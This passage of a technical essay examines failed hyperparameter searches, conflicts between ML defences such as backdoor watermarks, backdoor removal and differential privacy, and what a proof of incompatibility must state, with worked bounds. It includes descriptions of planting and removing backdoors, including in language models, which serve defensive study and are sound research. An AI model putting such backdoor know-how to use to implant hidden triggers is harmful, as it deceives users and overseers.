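If all $n$ draws do fail, one can ask how large $q$ could be before such a run of failures became implausible. Setting the probability to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the share of working settings:

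$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Random settings tried, all failing | 95% upper limit on the share that works | Chance of missing a region that covers 1% of the space |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 94% |
| 18 | 15% | 83% |
| 36 | 8% | 70% |
| 48 | 6% | 62% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% |

After six failures, more than a third of the settings could still work. Thirty-six failures are fairly strong evidence against a large working region but very weak evidence against a small one. If 10% of the settings worked, the probability of 36 failures in a row would be about 2%. If 1% worked, it would be about 70%. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that 1% of the settings work and that none do should be only 59% confident after 36 failures that none do.

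Realistically, only a small share of the settings may work. When Duddu and colleagues tried 18 settings for the two watermarks, one worked. If they had tried only six of those, chosen at random, they would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it. Four of their other searches had six settings, not counting the pruning threshold.

The table applies to random draws, not to grid searches. A grid of 3 × 4 × 3 settings has 36 points but tests at most four values of any one hyperparameter. If only one hyperparameter matters, the grid tests just three or four distinct values of it, while 36 random draws would test 36. A grid can also miss a working region that lies between its points, and repeating the same search will not find it.

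A grid can reveal a trend that a count of failures leaves out. Szyller and Asokan found that marking more of the training images did not improve the results for radioactive data under adversarial training. The loss difference stayed close to zero while accuracy fell, so there is little reason to expect success with 50% of them marked. If the three failures had instead been near misses that came closer to success at each value, there would have been more reason to expect it, even though the count would have been the same.

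The "share of the space" also depends on how one measures the space. Suppose a search covers learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, and only those between 0.0001 and 0.001 work. A rate drawn uniformly has about a 0.9% chance of falling in the working interval, while one drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale has a one-in-three chance. The same 36 failures would then be almost no evidence with uniform sampling but nearly conclusive with logarithmic sampling.

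However many settings the experimenters try, the limit applies only to the space they searched. It does not cover changing a hyperparameter that they held fixed, using a different watermark or adopting a new training method. Even a million failures would therefore not establish a fundamental incompatibility.

### Noise and the threshold for success

The arithmetic so far assumes that experimenters recognise every working setting they try. If random variation in training makes them miss half of them, the upper limit on the share of settings that work doubles, from 8% to 16% for 36 draws. Noise can also make a failed setting look successful, because the best of many uncertain results is likely to be partly lucky.

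The one conflict that Duddu and colleagues resolved completely shows how much the verdict depends on the threshold. On UTKFace, adding the dataset watermark had lowered the accuracy of the watermark in the model's answers from 78.10% (standard deviation 9.33 points over five runs) to 62.26%. The successful setting raised it to 70.19%, still about eight points below the single-defence average. They count the conflict as resolved because their rule accepts a result "similar" to the single-defence level. They don't define "similar", but their verdicts on this pair fit an allowance of one standard deviation.

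| Rule for watermark accuracy | Before tuning (62.26%) | After tuning (70.19%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least the single-defence average of 78.10% | Conflict | Conflict |
| No more than one standard deviation below it (68.77%) | Conflict | No conflict |
| No more than 30 points below it | No conflict | No conflict |

Tuning resolved this conflict only under the middle rule. The single defence's noisy baseline results made this easier by loosening the threshold. A pair that scored 69.52% on the same measure without retuning also counted as compatible.

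The eight-point improvement might be partly chance, since each average comes from only five runs. If the new setting had no effect, the probability of a gain at least this large would be about 1%, according to a *t*-test on the reported averages and standard deviations. But there were 17 new settings, and if none of them had any effect, the probability that at least one would show such a gain is closer to one in five.

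The successful setting watermarked 2% of the model's answers instead of 0.2%. This kind of watermark deliberately changes the predicted label, so honest users would receive ten times as many altered answers. The model's accuracy on ordinary images was also lower, at about 76% compared with 79% before tuning.

The partial success with pruning is even less certain. Before tuning, the average detection rate for the dataset watermark on FashionMNIST was 80%, with a standard deviation of 40 points over five runs. This fits four runs with perfect detection and one with none. After tuning, detection was perfect in all five runs. But if the true failure rate were still one in five, a setting would have five perfect runs about 33% of the time, and at least one of the five new settings would do so about 86% of the time. To find out whether tuning helped, the experimenters would have to train more models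 at the chosen setting, with new random seeds, and judge the setting on those runs alone.

### How the search space can decide the conclusion

More runs would reduce the noise at each setting, but they would not correct a badly chosen search space. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed that two reasonable search spaces can lead to contradictory conclusions. They repeated a 2017 experiment by Wilson and colleagues that compared training algorithms for an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The algorithms included stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same learning rate to every parameter, and Adam, which adapts its steps to each parameter.

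When Cooper and colleagues tuned the learning rate and left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults, SGD reached a higher test accuracy than Adam. When they also tuned a constant in Adam's formula, the two algorithms performed about equally well. The confidence intervals could not show that the result depended on the search space, because repeated runs only measure how much results vary within one search space.

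The searches for compatible defences have a similar weakness. Duddu and colleagues first tested each pair with hyperparameters that suited each defence alone, which favours the single defences. When they retuned a pair, they gave it the advantage by comparing its best setting with a single defence they had not retuned. For the two watermarks, the combination marked 2% of answers and the baseline marked 0.2%. A fairer test would tune the single defences and the combination equally thoroughly under the same limits.

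Cooper and colleagues describe the problem by imagining a demon who wants to mislead a researcher. The demon can choose the search space and the random seeds, run as many searches as its time allows, and delete any results it dislikes. Write $\mathcal{B}p$ for "the researcher concludes $p$", and $\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}p$ for "the demon has a strategy that is certain to bring this about in an expected time of at most $t$". A method of drawing conclusions is safe from this kind of deception if, for every claim $p$,

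$$\neg\big(\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}p\ \wedge\ \Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}\neg p\big).$$

The demon must not be able to produce both a conclusion and its opposite within the time limit. The comparison of SGD with Adam fails this condition.

Their proposed safeguard is a more sceptical researcher, who concludes $p$ only if the ordinary researcher would conclude $p$ and the demon could not have led the ordinary researcher to conclude the opposite:

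$$\mathcal{B}_*p\ \equiv\ \mathcal{B}p\ \wedge\ \neg\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}\neg p.$$

This researcher satisfies the condition because concluding $p$ requires that no strategy within time $t$ leads to "not $p$", and concluding "not $p$" requires that such a strategy exists. As a result, the researcher will often conclude nothing.

Usually nobody can check every strategy that the demon might use, so Cooper and colleagues also give a practical version based on random search. The researcher runs $KR$ random trials, divides them into $R$ groups of $K$, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this is safe if

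$$R\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}},$$

where $\gamma$ limits how far the permitted sampling distributions can differ. No setting may be more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely under one permitted distribution as under another.

For example, let $K=10$ and suppose the demon has time for 10,000 trials. If $\gamma=0.1$, so that the probabilities differ by at most about 11%, the researcher needs 53 groups, or 530 trials. If $\gamma=1$, the researcher needs about 47,000 trials, more than the demon has. The safeguard is therefore practical only if everyone already roughly agrees on where to search. It would not settle a dispute between someone who tunes Adam's extra constant and someone who leaves it fixed, because no finite $\gamma$ covers both distributions.

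In their own test, they first shifted the range for Adam's constant towards larger values until Adam's performance began to decline. They then ran 200 random trials for each algorithm, drew many small samples from those trials, and applied a relaxed version of the rule that requires only a stated share of the samples to agree. About 79% of the samples supported the conclusion that SGD does not outperform Adam. A researcher who required 75% agreement would accept this conclusion, but one who required 80% would draw no conclusion.

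Cooper and colleagues promise that conclusions will be consistent, but not that they will be true, which matters especially for conflicts between defences. Under the strict rule, a researcher can accept "no setting works" whenever every trial fails, because every group then fails too. Dividing the trials into groups adds no information about a small working region. The researcher can accept "some setting works" only if every group finds a working setting. If 1% of settings work, a group of ten random trials has less than a 10% chance of finding one, so the researcher would almost never accept this true claim. The rule is therefore better suited to comparing typical performance than to deciding whether a solution exists. A single setting that still works when the experimenters retrain the model with it is enough to show that a solution exists, however rare such settings are.

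### How to make a negative search more informative

Experimenters can learn more from a failed search if they fix the search space and thresholds in advance. Otherwise they can stop once the expected conflict appears, or keep adding hyperparameters until it disappears. They should also hold the guarantees fixed, including the alteration limit and $\epsilon$. Cooper and colleagues recommend that experimenters explain how they chose the space and make it wide enough to include values at which performance starts to decline.

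By that standard, some of the grids were too small. Duddu and colleagues' two successes both came from the smaller of two patch sizes and the largest share of marked data, 30%. The successful setting for the two watermarks also used the largest share of marked answers. Success at the edge of a grid is a reason to search beyond it, and three of the failed searches used the same values for patch size and marked data.

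Random draws from the chosen space make the upper limit on $q$ valid and test more values of each hyperparameter than a grid of the same size. Experimenters who want to concentrate on promising regions can add an adaptive search and report it separately, since its draws are not independent.

Testing a search on a problem with a known solution helps show whether it could have found a solution to a new one. The watermark that Thakkar and colleagues built from larger alterations would be a good test. Experimenters could make the size of those alterations a hyperparameter, start from values at which the defences conflict, and see whether the search finds the values that work. If the search finds the solution in nine of ten such test cases, a failure on a new pair of defences is about ten times as likely if no solution exists as it would be if there were one of similar difficulty. If it finds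 only two of ten, a failure is likely whether or not a solution exists. The test cases must resemble the new pair, because success on an easy problem gives little information about a hard one.

Finally, experimenters can show how the best result changes with the number of settings tried. For a pair of defences, they can score each setting by its worst margin, the smallest amount by which any measure clears its threshold, after putting the measures on a common scale. If they test $N$ random settings and sort the scores from $v_1$ (lowest) to $v_N$ (highest), the average best score in $n$ draws from these results is

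$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

The bracketed term is the probability that $v_i$ is the highest score drawn. If the average is still rising towards zero when $n$ reaches the full budget, the search probably stopped too early. If it levels off far below zero, more draws from the same space are unlikely to help, and the experimenters would do better to change the space or one of the methods.

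## What a proof of incompatibility has to state

One of the conflicts that tuning failed to resolve probably has a two-line proof. It arose when Duddu and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked model to remove backdoors. The owner's watermark and the simulated attacker's backdoor were both white patches of the same size, each on 10% of the training images. The table gives the results for this pair of defences and two similar pairs, with standard deviations over five runs.

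| Watermark and removal method | Dataset | Attack success rate | Watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the training data, fine-tuning | FashionMNIST | 10.18% ± 0.46 | 10.18% ± 0.46 |
| | UTKFace | 46.92% ± 36.92 | 46.92% ± 36.92 |
| Patch in the training data, pruning | FashionMNIST | 71.32% ± 14.11 | 71.31% ± 14.10 |
| | UTKFace | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Watermark in the training objective, pruning | FashionMNIST | 58.59% ± 19.22 | 58.65% ± 19.23 |
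| | UTKFace | 99.60% ± 0.37 | 99.73% ± 0.29 |

The most likely explanation is that both columns measure the share of patched test images that receive one particular label. This is an inference, because Duddu and colleagues don't say whether the owner and the attacker chose the same label. The UTKFace results support it, because that classifier has only two labels. If the owner and the attacker had chosen different ones, the two rates on the same patched images would add up to 100%, but for fine-tuning they add up to 93.84%. A copying error could also produce identical figures, but the tiny differences under pruning look more like two separate measurements of nearly the same thing. The code that Duddu and colleagues released could confirm this.

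If the inference is right, the proof is short. Let $x\oplus q$ be the image $x$ with the patch $q$ added, let $y^*$ be the chosen label, and let

$$r(F)=\Pr_x\big[\hat F(x\oplus q)=y^*\big].$$

Suppose a working watermark needs $r(F)\ge 70\%$ and successful removal needs $r(F)\le 15\%$. No number satisfies both conditions, so no model can satisfy both, regardless of its tuning, data or training method.

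The same coincidence can make two defences look compatible. Duddu and colleagues also combined a dataset watermark with a model watermark, each made with such patches. Both checks succeeded almost perfectly on the two datasets. If the two watermarks used the same patches and labels, a single backdoor passed both checks.

The proof is valid, but it rules out much less than "watermarking is incompatible with backdoor removal" suggests. How much it rules out depends on eight things that a complete proof has to state:

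1. the two guarantees, without reference to any method
2. the tasks or data distributions covered
3. the minimum utility
4. what the attacker and the defender know and can compute
5. the class of methods ruled out
6. the contradiction or lower bound
7. evidence that each guarantee is attainable alone at that utility
8. how the result changes when a requirement is relaxed

### Guarantees, tasks and utility

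If "removal" means fine-tuning on clean records, the proof applies only to fine-tuning, and another removal method could avoid the incompatibility. Defining removal as a property of the finished model solves that problem, but the property could be either that no patch triggers a chosen label or that no patch except the owner's does.

The proof works only for the stricter reading. If removal exempts the owner's secret trigger, a classifier can label every image correctly except those that carry the trigger, and both guarantees hold. This requires the owner's trigger to differ from the attacker's. The formal definitions in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* include such a condition, requiring that two randomly generated trigger sets almost never overlap. A plain white patch is therefore a poor choice, since an attacker may well choose it too.

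In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) build the exemption into their definition of backdoor removal for language models. The cleaned model must no longer give the attacker's response to the attacker's trigger, and the owner's key must still verify the watermark. They report an attack success rate of about 1% and about 99% accuracy on clean inputs, with the watermark preserved.

What a threshold means depends on the task. A tenth of the FashionMNIST test images belong to the target class, so a model that classifies them all correctly despite the patch has an attack success rate of about 10%, although Duddu and colleagues describe zero as the ideal. Their unprotected model scored 9.98% on the watermark check. With two equally common classes, the corresponding rate is about 50%, and a limit of 15% would exclude every model that classifies patched images correctly, watermarked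 or not.

The claim must also state a minimum utility, because otherwise a useless model may satisfy both guarantees. For example, if the owner and the attacker use different triggers, the model could recognise the owner's trigger and give every other image the same harmless label. The two-line proof is unusual because it needs no minimum utility, as its two requirements contradict each other at any accuracy.

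### What each side knows and can compute

Exempting the owner's trigger shows that a suitable model exists. It doesn't show that anyone can produce it from a model that contains both backdoors, since the person removing one backdoor has to know which one to keep.

Suppose that the owner and the attacker drew their triggers at random in the same way and trained them into the model in the same way. The remover sees only the finished model and some clean data. Swapping the two triggers changes nothing about what the remover is likely to see, so the remover is exactly as likely to keep the owner's trigger and delete the attacker's as to do the reverse. Both outcomes can't happen at once, and therefore

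$$\Pr[\text{keep the owner's trigger and delete the attacker's}]\le\tfrac12.$$

This bound holds for every removal method, even with unlimited computation and clean data. It does not apply if the remover has the owner's key or can exploit any other difference between the two backdoors. Rachapudi and colleagues assume that the watermark already withstands fine-tuning and editing, and they consider an attacker who adds a backdoor later by fine-tuning on poisoned data. Their results are therefore consistent with the bound.

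A proof of incompatibility must also state limits on computation carefully. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* calls a watermark unremovable if no efficient algorithm can turn the watermarked model into an equally accurate one that fails verification. The algorithm may ask for the correct label of any input. No watermark meets this definition as written, because training a new model from scratch is efficient and needs only those labels.

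The paper's definition of a persistent backdoor deals with this problem. A backdoor is persistent if any algorithm that can remove it within a certain time, while keeping the model accurate, can also produce an equally accurate model in that time from any starting model. A thief who removes the watermark then gains nothing from having stolen the model. Removals that ruin accuracy don't count under this definition. If an attacker's backdoor were persistent, that would itself be an incompatibility result, because anyone who didn't know the trigger would have to do about as much work to remove the backdoor as to train a new model.

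Whether real watermarks are persistent is a separate question. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that they are, with an attack that needs neither the trigger set nor any correct labels but takes about as long as training a network. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) also removes watermarks without knowing their pattern, using a small part of the training data. Keeping the trigger secret is evidently not enough to make a backdoor persistent.

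### Methods, attainability and relaxation

A proof of incompatibility should state exactly which methods it rules out. For the shared patch, the proof covers every possible classifier, but only watermarks that use the attacker's patch and label. The same experiments include a watermark in the model's answers, which doesn't use them. When Duddu and colleagues combined this watermark with fine-tuning on FashionMNIST, the attack success rate was 10.48%, watermark accuracy was 100%, and accuracy on ordinary images was 89.53%. This watermark identifies copies trained on the model's answers, so it doesn't help an owner whose model file is stolen, but the result refutes the broader claim that no proof of ownership can work with backdoor removal.

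A different design can also make a backdoor watermark harder to remove. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) ties the watermark to features that the model uses for its main task. In an experiment with stolen copies, a thief who combined pruning with fine-tuning had to prune 40% of the neurons to stop the owner from claiming ownership.

The contradiction or lower bound has to use both guarantees. Otherwise it may show only that one of them is unattainable. For the same reason, a proof also needs evidence that each can be met alone. On FashionMNIST, the watermark alone reached 99.91% at an accuracy of 90.15%, and fine-tuning alone reduced the attack success rate to 9.94% at an accuracy of 89.38%. Each is therefore attainable alone with a utility floor of, say, 85%. With a floor of 95%, every pair would count as incompatible on this network, since its accuracy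 was only 90.97% with no defence. On UTKFace, fine-tuning was unreliable even alone, leaving an average attack success rate of 56.62% with a standard deviation of 38 points, so a failed combination there is weak evidence of a conflict.

Relaxing a requirement shows how much the result depends on it. If removal may leave an attack success rate of up to 30%, and the owner only needs convincing evidence of the watermark, then a model that gives the chosen label to 25% of patched images satisfies both requirements. In a test with 1,000 such images, 250 matches would be about 16 standard deviations above the 100 expected from an unmarked model. A limit of 30% is lenient but not absurd, since Duddu and colleagues accept pruning as effective on FashionMNIST although it left a success rate of 66.44%.

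The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) raises a similar question about a theorem on predicting superhuman AI. According to the theorem, people can't precisely and consistently predict what such a system will do, but the proof doesn't rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough. A result that rules out only a perfect solution may not matter to someone who would accept an imperfect one.

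### Four strengths of result

Incompatibility results also differ in what it would take to get around them. Each row of the table gives a version for backdoors.

| Strength | Example | What could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible with unlimited data and computation | The owner and the attacker use the same patch and label | Changing a guarantee |
| Impossible below some sample size | The remover has too few records to identify the attacker's trigger | More records |
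| Impossible for efficient algorithms under a cryptographic assumption | The owner's trigger only looks random | Much more computation, or a false assumption |
| Impossible for one named training method | One way of unlearning destroys the watermark | Another method |

The symmetry argument can be extended to produce a sample-size result. Suppose that the attacker's poisoned images make up a share $\pi$ of the records from an outside supplier, and that the owner's triggers are not among those records. The remover may inspect $n$ of them at random. If none is poisoned, the two triggers remain indistinguishable and the chance of success is at most one half. Overall, then,

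$$\Pr[\text{success}]\le 1-\tfrac12(1-\pi)^n.$$

With 1% of the records poisoned, ten records allow a success rate of at most 55%, and reaching 95% takes at least 230 records. The distributed-learning bound by Allouah and colleagues also weakens with more data, since its privacy and interaction terms shrink as the participants collect more records. More data would not remove the incompatibility in Agarwal's theorem on privacy and fairness, which holds even for an algorithm with access to the whole population.

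For a result about efficient algorithms, suppose that the attacker's trigger is random but the owner generates a trigger from a secret key with a pseudorandom generator. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the generator's output from random data. A remover with unlimited computing power could try every key, find the one that produces a trigger the model recognises, and keep that trigger. An efficient remover can't succeed with probability noticeably above one half.

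To prove this, assume that some efficient remover does better. It could then be used to test whether a string is random or came from the generator. The tester uses the string as the owner's trigger, trains a model with that trigger and a random one for the attacker, and runs the remover. The remover succeeds at most half the time if the string is random, but noticeably more often if it came from the generator. Repeating the test would therefore distinguish generated strings from random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the generator is secure. Cryptographers widely believe that secure generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

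A result about one training method is the weakest of the four. Rachapudi and colleagues remove backdoors by teaching the model some additional data and then making it unlearn that data. Unlearning with gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the added data, removed the backdoors but corrupted the watermark. They then switched to a method that rotates the model's internal representations and report that it preserved the watermark. Even a proof that gradient ascent always destroys watermarks would not have applied to the new method.

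### Common proof techniques

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility theorems by mechanism into five groups: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. Their examples illustrate four techniques useful for proving that defences conflict.

A *direct contradiction* derives inconsistent requirements from the guarantees, as with the shared patch. One of the trade-off results in the survey is the fairness impossibility theorem, a version of which follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a bank accepts a share $t$ of the applicants in a group who would repay, and that a share $v$ of those it accepts do repay. If a share $p$ of the whole group would repay, the bank accepts the following share of those who would not:

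$$t\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}.$$

Suppose $t$ and $v$ are both 80% in each of two groups. If half of one group would repay, the bank wrongly accepts 20% of that group's non-payers. If a fifth of the other group would repay, it wrongly accepts 5% of theirs. The bank can't make all three rates equal across the groups unless the groups repay at the same rate or its predictions are perfect in a relevant sense, such as never accepting a non-payer.

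*Indistinguishability* arguments use two situations that look the same to the algorithm but require different answers. In the survey's example, an observer tries to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. A chess player may want to win and plan well, or want to lose and make plans that always backfire. Both explanations predict the same moves, so watching more games would not help. According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, so the observer has to make further assumptions. In proofs about differential privacy, the two situations are datasets that differ in a few records, and the privacy guarantee requires the algorithm's outputs on them to be similar.

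*Constructing a distribution* means choosing data on which every method does badly. No-free-lunch theorems do this by treating all possible problems as equally likely. In a simple version, a fair coin toss determines each input's label. The training labels then carry no information about the others, so every method has an expected accuracy of 50% on new inputs. For every method, there is therefore at least one fixed labelling on which its accuracy is no better than 50%, which gives the "for every method there is a task" form of a fundamental claim. The survey also notes that learning becomes possible once the problems have more structure, so the result may not apply to real data.

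A *reduction* shows that solving one problem would also solve another that is known or believed to be unsolvable. The survey describes a theorem that no general procedure can recognise in advance every program that would harm people. If such a procedure existed, one could find out whether any harmless program ever stops by writing a new program that runs it and then does harm, and applying the procedure to the new program. The new program would do harm exactly when the original stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for all programs whether they stop, so the harm-detecting procedure can't exist either. The pseudorandom-generator argument has the same structure but relies on a problem that is only believed to be hard.

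Turing's result does not apply directly to backdoors in an image classifier, because the classifier always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs. Trying every image would eventually reveal every trigger, but for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, there are about $10^{1888}$ images to try. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation, and a proof has to show that no shortcut avoids it.

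### Why a matching algorithm matters

A lower bound can be correct and still be far below the number of records actually needed. Suppose a proof shows that a remover needs at least 20 records, while the best known method needs 20,000. The proof may be too weak, the method may use more records than necessary, or both. Only an algorithm that achieves the bound can show which is true.

With unlimited computation, an algorithm can achieve the bound of 230 records. The remover recovers both triggers from the model by trying all possible inputs, then looks for them in the sampled records. If one appears, it must be the attacker's, and the remover deletes it. If neither appears, the remover picks one of the two to delete with a fair coin toss. This succeeds with probability exactly $1-\tfrac12(1-\pi)^n$, so 230 records are both necessary and sufficient.

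A matching algorithm has to operate under the same conditions as the lower bound. This one uses unlimited computation, so it doesn't show that an efficient remover could succeed with 230 records. It also wouldn't match the bound if it needed the owner's key, because the bound applies to removers without the key.

When two defences conflict in experiments, an algorithm that matches the proven minimum loss shows how much of the observed loss is unavoidable and how much a better method could recover. Suppose a combination loses 20 points of accuracy and a theorem proves that at least 2 are unavoidable. Without a matching algorithm, nobody knows whether the other 18 come from the guarantees or from the methods. An algorithm that loses only 2 points on the same tasks would show that the 18 came from the methods.

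## A worked proof for watermarks under differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how accurate a backdoor watermark can be, so every training method that satisfies it loses at least a certain amount of watermark accuracy. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy in a few lines of algebra. It is not a published theorem about the experiments by Szyller and Asokan, but it helps to interpret their results.

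The proof assumes that the owner draws each trigger's label uniformly at random from $m$ classes, independently of everything else. It holds for any network, any amount of computing power and any accuracy on ordinary images.

### When neighbouring datasets differ by a replaced record

Differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, which can mean that one record is replaced or that one is added or removed. These two definitions give different upper bounds. The proof starts with replacement.

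Take one trigger image $x$ and hold every other record fixed, including the other triggers. Let $D_y$ be the training set in which $x$ has the label $y$, and let $p_y(z)$ be the probability that a model trained on $D_y$ gives $x$ the label $z$. The owner chooses $y$ uniformly, so the expected accuracy on this trigger is

$$a=\frac1m\sum_{y}p_y(y).$$

1. For any two different labels $y$ and $y'$, the datasets $D_y$ and $D_{y'}$ are neighbours. Applying the privacy inequality to the set of models that label $x$ as $y$ gives
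$$p_y(y)\le e^{\epsilon}p_{y'}(y)+\delta.$$
2. There are $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different labels. Each $p_y(y)$ appears in $m-1$ of the inequalities, so adding them all up gives
$$(m-1)\,ma\le e^{\epsilon}\sum_{y'}\sum_{y\ne y'}p_{y'}(y)+m(m-1)\delta.$$
3. A model gives $x$ exactly one label, so the inner sum is $1-p_{y'}(y')$, the probability of a wrong answer on $D_{y'}$. The double sum is therefore $m(1-a)$.
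4. Dividing by $m$ gives $(m-1)a\le e^{\epsilon}(1-a)+(m-1)\delta$, and solving for $a$ gives

$$a\le\frac{e^{\epsilon}+(m-1)\delta}{e^{\epsilon}+m-1}.$$

If a private model often outputs "shoe" when the owner chose "shoe" as the trigger's label, it must also output "shoe" fairly often when the owner chose a different label, which makes the output wrong. The inequality holds for every trigger, whatever the other records are, so it also limits the average accuracy over the whole trigger set.

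When $\delta=0$, no tighter ceiling follows from $\epsilon$ alone, because randomised response reaches this one. It releases the true label with probability $e^{\epsilon}/(e^{\epsilon}+m-1)$ and otherwise releases a wrong label chosen at random.

### When neighbouring datasets differ by an added or removed record

Under the second reading, $D_y$ and $D_{y'}$ are two steps apart, because changing a label means removing one record and adding another. Comparing each $D_y$ with $D_0$, the dataset without the trigger, gives a lower ceiling than doubling $\epsilon$ in the formula above.

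Let $q(y)$ be the probability that a model trained on $D_0$ labels $x$ as $y$. These probabilities add up to 1. Privacy gives $p_y(y)\le e^{\epsilon}q(y)+\delta$, and averaging over the labels gives $a\le e^{\epsilon}/m+\delta$. Privacy also limits the probability of a wrong answer, since $1-q(y)\le e^{\epsilon}(1-p_y(y))+\delta$. Averaging this inequality gives a second limit, and both must hold:

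$$a\le\min\Big\{\frac{e^{\epsilon}}{m}+\delta,\ \ 1-e^{-\epsilon}\Big(1-\frac1m-\delta\Big)\Big\}.$$

With ten classes and negligible $\delta$, the ceilings are as follows.

| $\epsilon$ | Replacing a record | Adding or removing a record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 27% |
| 2 | 45% | 74% |
| 3 | 69% | 95.5% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 99.97% |

### Comparison with the measured accuracy

Szyller and Asokan used ten classes, $\epsilon=3$ and a $\delta$ of at most $10^{-5}$, so $\delta$ hardly matters in these formulas. Subtracting each ceiling from the accuracy of the watermark alone gives the loss that privacy makes unavoidable.

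| Dataset | Watermark alone | With DP-SGD | Measured loss | Unavoidable loss (replacement) | Unavoidable loss (adding or removing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 36% | 61 points | 28 points | 1.5 points |
| FashionMNIST | 99% | 30% | 69 points | 30 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 12% | 85 points | 28 points | 1.5 points |

All three results are well below both ceilings, so the privacy guarantee does not explain the whole loss, and a better method may exist.

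Neither ceiling proves a conflict at $\epsilon=3$ under the 30-point allowance. The replacement ceiling is only about two points above the required 67% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On FashionMNIST, it is less than a tenth of a point above the required 69%, a margin smaller than the rounding in the reported accuracy. At $\epsilon=2.9$, this ceiling would prove a conflict on all three datasets. The ceiling for adding or removing a record does so only up to about $\epsilon=1.9$, so both prove a conflict at $\epsilon=1$.

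Even if the two defences conflict under this rule, the owner may still be able to prove ownership. With 1,000 triggers, a model at the 23% ceiling would match about 230 labels, which is about 14 standard deviations above the 100 expected from an unmarked model.

### Which definition the experiments used

Szyller and Asokan define neighbouring datasets only as ones that "differ in one record", and they don't say how they calculated $\epsilon$. Common practice suggests they mean adding or removing a record, which is the default definition in dp_accounting, a software library for such calculations. JAX Privacy's *Source code for jax_privacy.accounting.analysis* pairs the usual assumption that each record enters a batch independently at random with either that definition or one that blanks out a record. The second ceiling also covers blanking, because the blanked dataset serves as $D_0$. The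 higher ceiling is therefore probably the relevant one, but the paper alone is not enough to confirm this.

If the training procedure can handle trigger images separately, a deliberately crude method removes the conflict at $\epsilon=3$. The owner fixes a list of trigger images in advance and trains on all other images with DP-SGD. For each trigger image, the owner adds an entry to a lookup table, with the correct label 95.5% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. If the dataset contains no record for that image, or more than one, the entry is a uniformly random label. Adding or removing a record affects either one table entry or the DP-SGD training, but not both, so the procedure still satisfies $\epsilon=3$. Expected watermark accuracy is 95.5%, and accuracy on ordinary images is the same as with DP-SGD alone.

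A thief could delete the table, so this construction is useless as a practical watermark. But it shows that privacy and high watermark accuracy are compatible at $\epsilon=3$ under this definition. A proof that privacy conflicts with *ownership* would need an additional requirement, such as resistance to removal.

### Why DP-SGD may stay far below the ceiling

Methods with the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ can protect a secret to very different degrees. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) cites earlier work that found such differences in how well an attacker can reconstruct a training record. Randomised response leaks as much as $\epsilon$ allows on every trigger. Gaussian noise, which DP-SGD uses, must be large enough to make rare, very revealing outcomes almost impossible, so it hides much more in a typical run.

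A rough calculation shows the size of the difference. Treat the whole of DP-SGD as a single release with Gaussian noise, a common approximation when training takes many small steps. Let $\mu$ be the largest shift that one record can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For adding or removing a record, the ceiling becomes

$$a\le\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1/m)+\mu\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. At $\epsilon=3$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the values for the two greyscale datasets, $\mu$ is about 0.65. The ceiling falls from 95.5% to about 26%.

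If this estimate is right, no tuning of DP-SGD at that privacy level would bring such a watermark's accuracy near 67%. The two methods would then conflict at every setting, although the lookup table shows that the privacy guarantee itself allows much higher accuracy.

But the measured averages of 36% and 30% are above 26%, so some assumption probably fails in these experiments. The true $\epsilon$ may have been larger than the reported one. Programs often shuffle the data into batches, while the calculation of $\epsilon$ assumes independent random sampling, and this mismatch can overstate the privacy. Or the labels may not have been independent. Szyller and Asokan call them random but don't say how they drew them. If similar trigger images shared a label, they could have reinforced one another, which would also fit the finding that adding triggers raised watermark accuracy.

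### The connection with privacy auditing

The same inequality also shows that if someone recovers secret labels more often than a given $\epsilon$ permits, the training was less private than that $\epsilon$ implies. A privacy audit uses this principle to measure a lower bound on $\epsilon$ and compare it with the calculated upper bound.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to do this without training hundreds of models. The auditor prepares many test records, called canaries, and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After a single training run, the auditor guesses the outcomes of the tosses from the model and may abstain on some. If the training satisfies $(\epsilon,0)$-differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most

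$$\frac{e^{\epsilon}}{e^{\epsilon}+1}.$$

This is the replacement ceiling with $m=2$. The auditor guesses whether a record was present, while the watermark test checks which label it had, but changing either secret produces a neighbouring dataset, so the algebra is the same. For a single guess with $\delta>0$, the main theorem by Steinke and colleagues gives $(e^{\epsilon}+2\delta)/(e^{\epsilon}+1)$, while the derivation above has $\delta$ in place of $2\delta$. Their more general version allows a canary to be included with probability $p$, and setting $p=1/m$ gives the $m$-class ceiling for a guess that the canary was included.

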